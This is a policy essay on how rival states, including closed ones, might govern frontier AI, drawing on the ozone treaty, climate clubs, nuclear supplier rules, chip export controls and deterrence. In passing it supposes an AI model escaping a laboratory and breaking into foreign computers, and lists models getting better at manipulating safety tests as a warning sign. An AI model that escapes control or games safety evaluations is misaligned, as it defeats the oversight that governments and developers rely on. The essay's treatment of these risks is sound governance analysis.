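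Chatham House also expects that lasting rules may come only after a crisis. If so, a communication channel already in place between governments could be worth more than its modest terms suggest. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A model that escaped from an American laboratory and broke into Chinese computers would look much like an American cyberattack, and a prompt, believable call could prevent retaliation.

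A communication channel between governments helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. An official in a closed state may be afraid to take such a call before the leadership has decided what to say, and by then the first hours, when a warning is most useful, may have passed.

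The incident channel is probably worth having, but the military pledge deserves little weight until both governments publish the same text. The charge that these two measures have replaced real limits is so far unproven. It would be more convincing if either government cited the dialogue as a reason to reject Guterres's framework, or if another year passed without a definition of an incident. A joint exercise in which each side had to report an imaginary accident within a few hours would be an easy way to test whether the channel works.

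## Routes that change what states gain and lose

Dialogues and accident reports do little to change each government's reasons for racing. Some agreements have changed governments' incentives by raising the cost of staying outside or lowering the cost of joining. The treaty protecting the ozone layer did both, and the Soviet Union was among its early members.

### How the ozone treaty made joining pay

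CFCs released in any country thin the ozone layer for everyone, so each government could hope that others would make the cuts. A country might even have profited from staying out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, because manufacturers could have moved their factories there and sold CFCs from it.

The negotiators closed off this option by restricting trade with non-members. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. The import ban later covered products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* describes the trade limits as a way to stop factories relocating. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that the limits became more powerful over time because each new member shrank the market left to outsiders.

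Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 10 more than it gains from its own cuts. Under the treaty's trade limits, a country that stays out loses trade worth 20 if all its trading partners are members, and 10 if half of them are. It is then better off joining once members account for more than half of its trade. Without the limits, it would be better off staying out whatever other countries did. The limits therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If a fund covers 6 of the 10, the country is better off joining once members account for more than a fifth of its trade.

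Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, credits the Montreal Protocol's success to credible sanctions and well-designed compliance rules. The sanctions were credible partly because manufacturers in member countries gained when cheap imports from non-members stopped. The Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, put every sector and greenhouse gas into one agreement, which Barrett argues made it only as enforceable as its weakest part.

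The ozone problem was also easier than most. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the benefits to the United States of doing so would have exceeded $1 trillion. The richest states therefore had reason to act whatever others did, and the trade limits were needed mainly to bring in the rest.

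### Manufacturers, poorer countries and the Soviet Union

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and it campaigned against limits for years. In September 1986 it publicly supported an international limit. In March 1988, nine days after the scientific panel's report on ozone loss, it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

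Substitutes for CFCs cost more, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal. A limit on CFCs created a market for the substitutes, and large chemical companies were best placed to supply it. CFCs also brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue. A similar change would be much harder for OpenAI and Anthropic, because frontier models are nearly their whole business.

China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Their people used few CFCs, but demand for refrigerators was growing fast enough to offset much of the reduction elsewhere. Developing countries that joined had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members created a Multilateral Fund to pay these countries' added costs of switching from CFCs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2021 the fund had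 paid out $3.63 billion, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Polluting the Protocol* (2024), or about $120 million a year.

China and India had feared that they would depend on Western companies for substitutes, but this fear proved largely wrong. Seidel, Ye and Andersen (2015), in *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol*, found that the two countries were making half of the world's HFCs, one of the main groups of substitutes. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them too.

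The Soviet Union wanted an exception for factories in its current five-year plan, and the negotiators wrote one without naming the country. Under the text reproduced in the Attorney General's Chambers' *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2023), a country could add the output of plants already under construction to its 1986 baseline if it finished them by the end of 1990 and its consumption stayed below half a kilogram per person. The Soviet Union joined in November 1988.

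Russia later missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted where it could sell them but also offered help. According to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*, donors agreed to compensate the Russian producers, on top of $10 million from an environmental fund. The head of the UN's environment programme said the closures would remove half the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons, which are related chemicals. Russia stopped production in 2000. Neither the Soviet Union nor China had to loosen its controls on speech to take part.

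### The illegal factories in eastern China

By 2010 almost all legal production of CFCs had ended. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US government's atmospheric research agency and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, and that the increase probably came from eastern Asia.

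The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese makers of insulating foam. Staff at 18 companies in ten provinces said they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half or more of the global rise to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

Chinese officials disputed the scale of the problem, but they inspected factories, shut down illegal producers and prosecuted some offenders. By 2019 emissions from the region had fallen to their pre-2013 level. The breach had lasted about six years. It led the treaty's members to examine what had gone wrong, and they found weaknesses in their own institutions, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*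 (2025).

This is an encouraging case of a closed state correcting a breach. The gas drifted to instruments in freer countries, so the Chinese government could not hide it. The government also had little reason to defend small foam companies that were breaking its own laws. It might have behaved differently if the breach had been a military project.

### Conditions that AI and biotechnology lack

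Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so the Montreal Protocol could still work if a few countries cheated for a few years. Engineered viruses and AI that escapes human control are weakest-link problems, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful country. A club that brought in 95 percent of countries might still fail to prevent a disaster that starts in one of the others.

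CFCs also had substitutes, but no safer product yet does everything a frontier model does, and a biologist studying a dangerous virus often needs that virus. A trade ban is easier to enforce against tanks of gas than against software or written instructions. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that the largest openly available models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

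Better training methods make the problem worse. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 after a little over four years at the slower rate, or after about 14 months at the faster one.

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to the CFCs whose trade the ozone treaty restricted. The supply of these chips depends on a handful of companies, and a group of governments that controlled it could offer chips to members and withhold them from outsiders.

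### Nordhaus's climate club

A club is a group of states that gives benefits to its members and withholds them from others. The economist William Nordhaus worked out how one might reduce carbon emissions. His *Climate Clubs* (2015) assumes the same kind of selfish government whose carbon prices Schmidt and colleagues tried to predict, but measures a country's size by its output instead of its population. If a tonne does $25 of damage worldwide and there are ten equal countries, each bears $2.50 of the damage and charges that much. If all ten agreed to act as one, they would charge $25. But a country that left the agreement could go back to $2.50 while the other nine still charged $22.50, so it would save most of its costs and keep most of the benefit. Nordhaus finds that without penalties the only stable groups have two or three members. Real carbon prices don't follow this pattern, but the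 temptation to leave doesn't depend on the exact figures.

Nordhaus's remedy is a tariff on everything the club imports from outsiders, whatever its carbon content. The table gives his example of whether the United States should join a club with a $25 carbon price when all other rich countries have joined. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out | Advantage of joining |
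|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff on outsiders | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 percent tariff on outsiders | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The country loses $15.6 billion a year from the tariffs if it stays outside the club, but gains $36.7 billion by charging them to nonmembers if it joins. This gain is why members would be willing to impose the penalty. In standard trade theory, a large economy can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers absorb part of it by lowering their prices.

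Nordhaus then simulated the choices of 15 countries and regions. No region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25, a 3 percent tariff secured all the possible gains, and at $50, a 5 percent tariff secured nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring everyone in, because many preferred to pay it. The same limit should apply to AI. States won't give up more to join a club than they would lose by staying out, and a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power may accept almost any tariff rather than join.

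The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, allowed for retaliation and still found that clubs could work, depending on who founded them. A club founded by the European Union and the United States could bring in every country at a carbon price of $53 and cut world emissions by 18.6 percent. With China as a third founder, the price could rise to $89 and the cut to 28 percent. Taxing imports for their carbon content, without a club, achieved only 3.4 percent of what an ideal worldwide carbon price would. An AI club would similarly be much stronger with China as a founder than as a group formed against it.

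Critics object that clubs lack legitimacy because a few rich countries write the rules and punish others for not adopting them. Nordhaus concedes part of this. His tariffs would conflict with trade law, so he proposes amending it to allow them and to forbid retaliation, but the countries facing the tariffs would have to accept those amendments. He would exempt the poorest countries, but he rules out payments between members because they can lead groups of countries to break away for a better share. The Montreal Protocol did pay its poorer members, and it lasted. Its fund covered the costs of switching and did not try to divide all the gains, which may explain why groups of members did not break away.

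A penalty for staying outside is also weaker against closed states, because other governments can see whether a country has joined but not always whether it keeps the rules. A closed state may simply sign to avoid the penalty and then cheat.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI safety and security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, has no penalties. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. The three states may have signed later, since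 the declaration is open to new signatories according to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), but that does not explain why Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch government's list.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. Google has no general objection to such pledges, since it signed the ten commitments of the Dumfries House Principles in December. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes these commitments as guidance for responsible development.

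Developers that signed the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut models down, even during training. They also promised to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. A signatory that breaks these promises faces no penalty, and a country loses nothing by staying out. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration had no means of enforcement.

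Nordhaus's theory predicts that agreements without penalties will be either small or undemanding, and the Paris Call is both. It could still be the start of a club. The only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips is Dutch, and Japan makes other essential equipment. If the Netherlands, Japan and their partners made access to that equipment depend on safety rules, outsiders would have a reason to join. Neither country has proposed this, and both already restrict such exports to China for reasons unrelated to safety rules. The promise to protect whistleblowers would matter most in closed states, but Bahrain, which has jailed many critics of its government, could sign it without changing anything.

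### Controlling supplies

Suppliers can also limit a technology without the buyers' agreement. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in secret to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. The two superpowers were rivals, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

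The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, including China. Since 1992 members have agreed to sell reactors and nuclear fuel to states without recognised nuclear arsenals only if those states open all their nuclear sites to international inspection. The rules are voluntary and leave gaps. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan bought parts from European companies for his country's programme, and his network later sold equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from the inspection requirement, which supported the complaint that powerful states make exceptions for their friends.

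A closed state in such a group has to control its own exporters, and the Chinese sale of ring magnets to Pakistan shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether the state is trying. Outsiders have some independent evidence, because exports leave the country and foreign intelligence may be watching the buyer.

Biology has a similar point of control in the companies that make DNA to order. Many compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This costs money, so a company that skips the checks can charge less. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Governments could reward companies that do the checks by requiring government-funded scientists to buy only from them. The United States adopted such a rule in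 2024, but President Trump ordered it revised in 2025.

Foreign testers can check whether a company in a closed state follows this rule by placing trial orders, without relying on local whistleblowers. They cannot do this with a military institute that makes its own DNA. Small machines that print DNA in an ordinary laboratory will widen this gap unless manufacturers build the checks into them.

### Chips as a barrier or a bargaining tool

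The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have partly avoided the limits by renting chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department responded by scrutinising sales to third-party data centres more closely (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), foreign data centres that serve companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran must identify their end users. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face further licensing requirements.

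The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied against earlier controls. He resigned the week before the rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the Commerce Department might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that American officials were preparing for a Chinese response.

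Supporters of the controls say that if Chinese developers stay further behind, American ones can spend longer on safety without losing their lead. The controls also let Washington offer China more chips in return for limits on training and for inspections of the data centres that used them. Fewer smuggled chips would make such an agreement easier to check.

Opponents say the controls persuade Chinese leaders that the United States wants to hold their country back, which makes American safety proposals look like another attempt to do so. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, whose output would be harder to track. China can retaliate too. In October 2025 it announced broad restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that the world's electronics and arms industries need, and suspended them only after the United States made concessions.

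The Montreal Protocol's trade limits ended for any country that joined, but China cannot escape US chip controls by accepting a safety rule, so the controls give it no reason to accept one. The United States could turn them into a bargaining tool by stating publicly which chips China could get in return for which limits and inspections. China would then have to decide whether the chips were worth letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. Without such an offer, the controls probably gain some time but make agreement harder later.

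### Restraint without a treaty

A government can also hold back first and hope that others follow. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stockpile. His advisers thought that these weapons added little to the country's nuclear arsenal and that developing them would show poorer states a cheap way to kill many people. The decision helped produce the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme in the years that followed.

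American deception may have contributed. According to the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff, the FBI had used a double agent to convince Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its own germ weapons programme. Nixon could accept the risk of Soviet cheating when he renounced germ weapons, because he still had nuclear weapons. A government that gave up frontier AI might have nothing comparable to fall back on.

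The nuclear cuts of 1991 went better. On 27 September, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from land forces around the world and from its surface ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries took thousands of weapons out of service much faster than a treaty would have allowed. Both leaders feared that weapons could get out of government control as the Soviet Union broke up, and both countries had more weapons than they needed.

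The speed came partly from leaving out inspections. The United States could not confirm how many weapons Russia destroyed, and it later accused Russia of not keeping all its promises. Other countries may also fail to reciprocate. Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests in August 1985, but the United States continued testing, and he resumed in February 1987. Unilateral restraint requires little of a closed state beyond a leader who can make the armed forces obey, but it gives other countries little evidence that they have obeyed.

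A company can try the same thing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment, while continuing smaller-scale research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

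Such a small effect is plausible when competitors continue and the company's own researchers keep working. The estimate comes from a model and does not show whether others will copy the delay. If Anthropic's rivals delayed their training too, the effect could be much larger. A Chinese company would have more reason to respond if it could verify the delay, which it cannot do from an announcement alone.

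### Agreeing in advance when to slow down

Governments that disagree about the danger today might still agree on what would change their minds. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries choose early warning signs and decide beforehand which kinds of development would slow or stop when those signs appear. The suggested signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models becoming better at manipulating safety tests, and sudden increases in computing use.

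An agreement that limits a technology only once warning signs appear suits governments that disagree about how likely disaster is. A government that thinks disaster very unlikely expects never to have to slow down, so it gives up little by signing, while a worried government gets a limit that begins when the danger grows. CnAISDA's founding proposal for early warning thresholds suggests that some Chinese experts would be open to such an agreement.

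The laboratory that first sees a warning sign may be in the lead and have the most to lose by reporting it. Wagman accepts that verification can't be perfect, and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough to deter it. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks treat transactions with those countries more cautiously, so a bad rating can hurt even a non-member. But the task force relies on inspectors who visit banks and ministries. An AI agreement would need similar visits to closed laboratories, or staff who could safely report a warning sign to someone outside.

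### Deterrence by threat

"Superintelligence Strategy", one of the American essays that Chinese media covered, describes how states could threaten to disable any rival project that comes close to AI dominance. A government would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. It would not need its rival's consent or a treaty.

A government that planned to attack any rival that crossed an agreed line would need to know what the rival was doing. Suppose a rival crosses the line in one year out of twenty, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 80 percent of those years but also in 10 percent of the others. Only about 30 percent of alarms would be true, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a country that had not crossed the line. Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely, which gives a closed state a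 reason to reveal more about its projects, but the threat of attack also gives it a reason to move them underground.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the dangers of a race to AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. If governments believe the winner could dominate everyone else, each has a reason to attack before a rival wins, especially if the leader cannot credibly promise restraint. The paper favors cooperation, perhaps supported by carefully designed deterrence. It also argues that governments should not treat a rival's decision to race as fixed, because their own conduct influences it.

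Attacks can also destroy the information that later agreements need. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm where its most highly enriched uranium was. Deterrence may discourage a state from openly trying to gain dominance, but relying on it instead of verification is dangerous when the state is closed.

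### The objection to global control

R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* calls control of AI by a global regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work". The institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries advance. It also warns that reducing one grave danger can create another, including war. It prefers constant communication, professional norms and informal agreements, while the United States keeps its capabilities equal to its adversaries'.

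The first argument is too sweeping. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union accepted limits on missile defences, which it could check for itself, and on CFCs, which required little sacrifice. The argument does apply to a limit that nobody can check. The warning about war is harder to answer, because a ban on training would ultimately require some response to a state that refused it, and attacking a nuclear power's data centres could be worse than the breach.

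A world regulator might also abuse its power. Governments that censor their own citizens would have a say in running it, and they could use control over AI to restrict research or speech in other countries. A narrower body that tracked large stocks of chips and inspected the biggest training runs would have fewer opportunities for such abuse than one that licensed all AI. It would also be less able to control small hidden projects, which matter more each year as training becomes cheaper.
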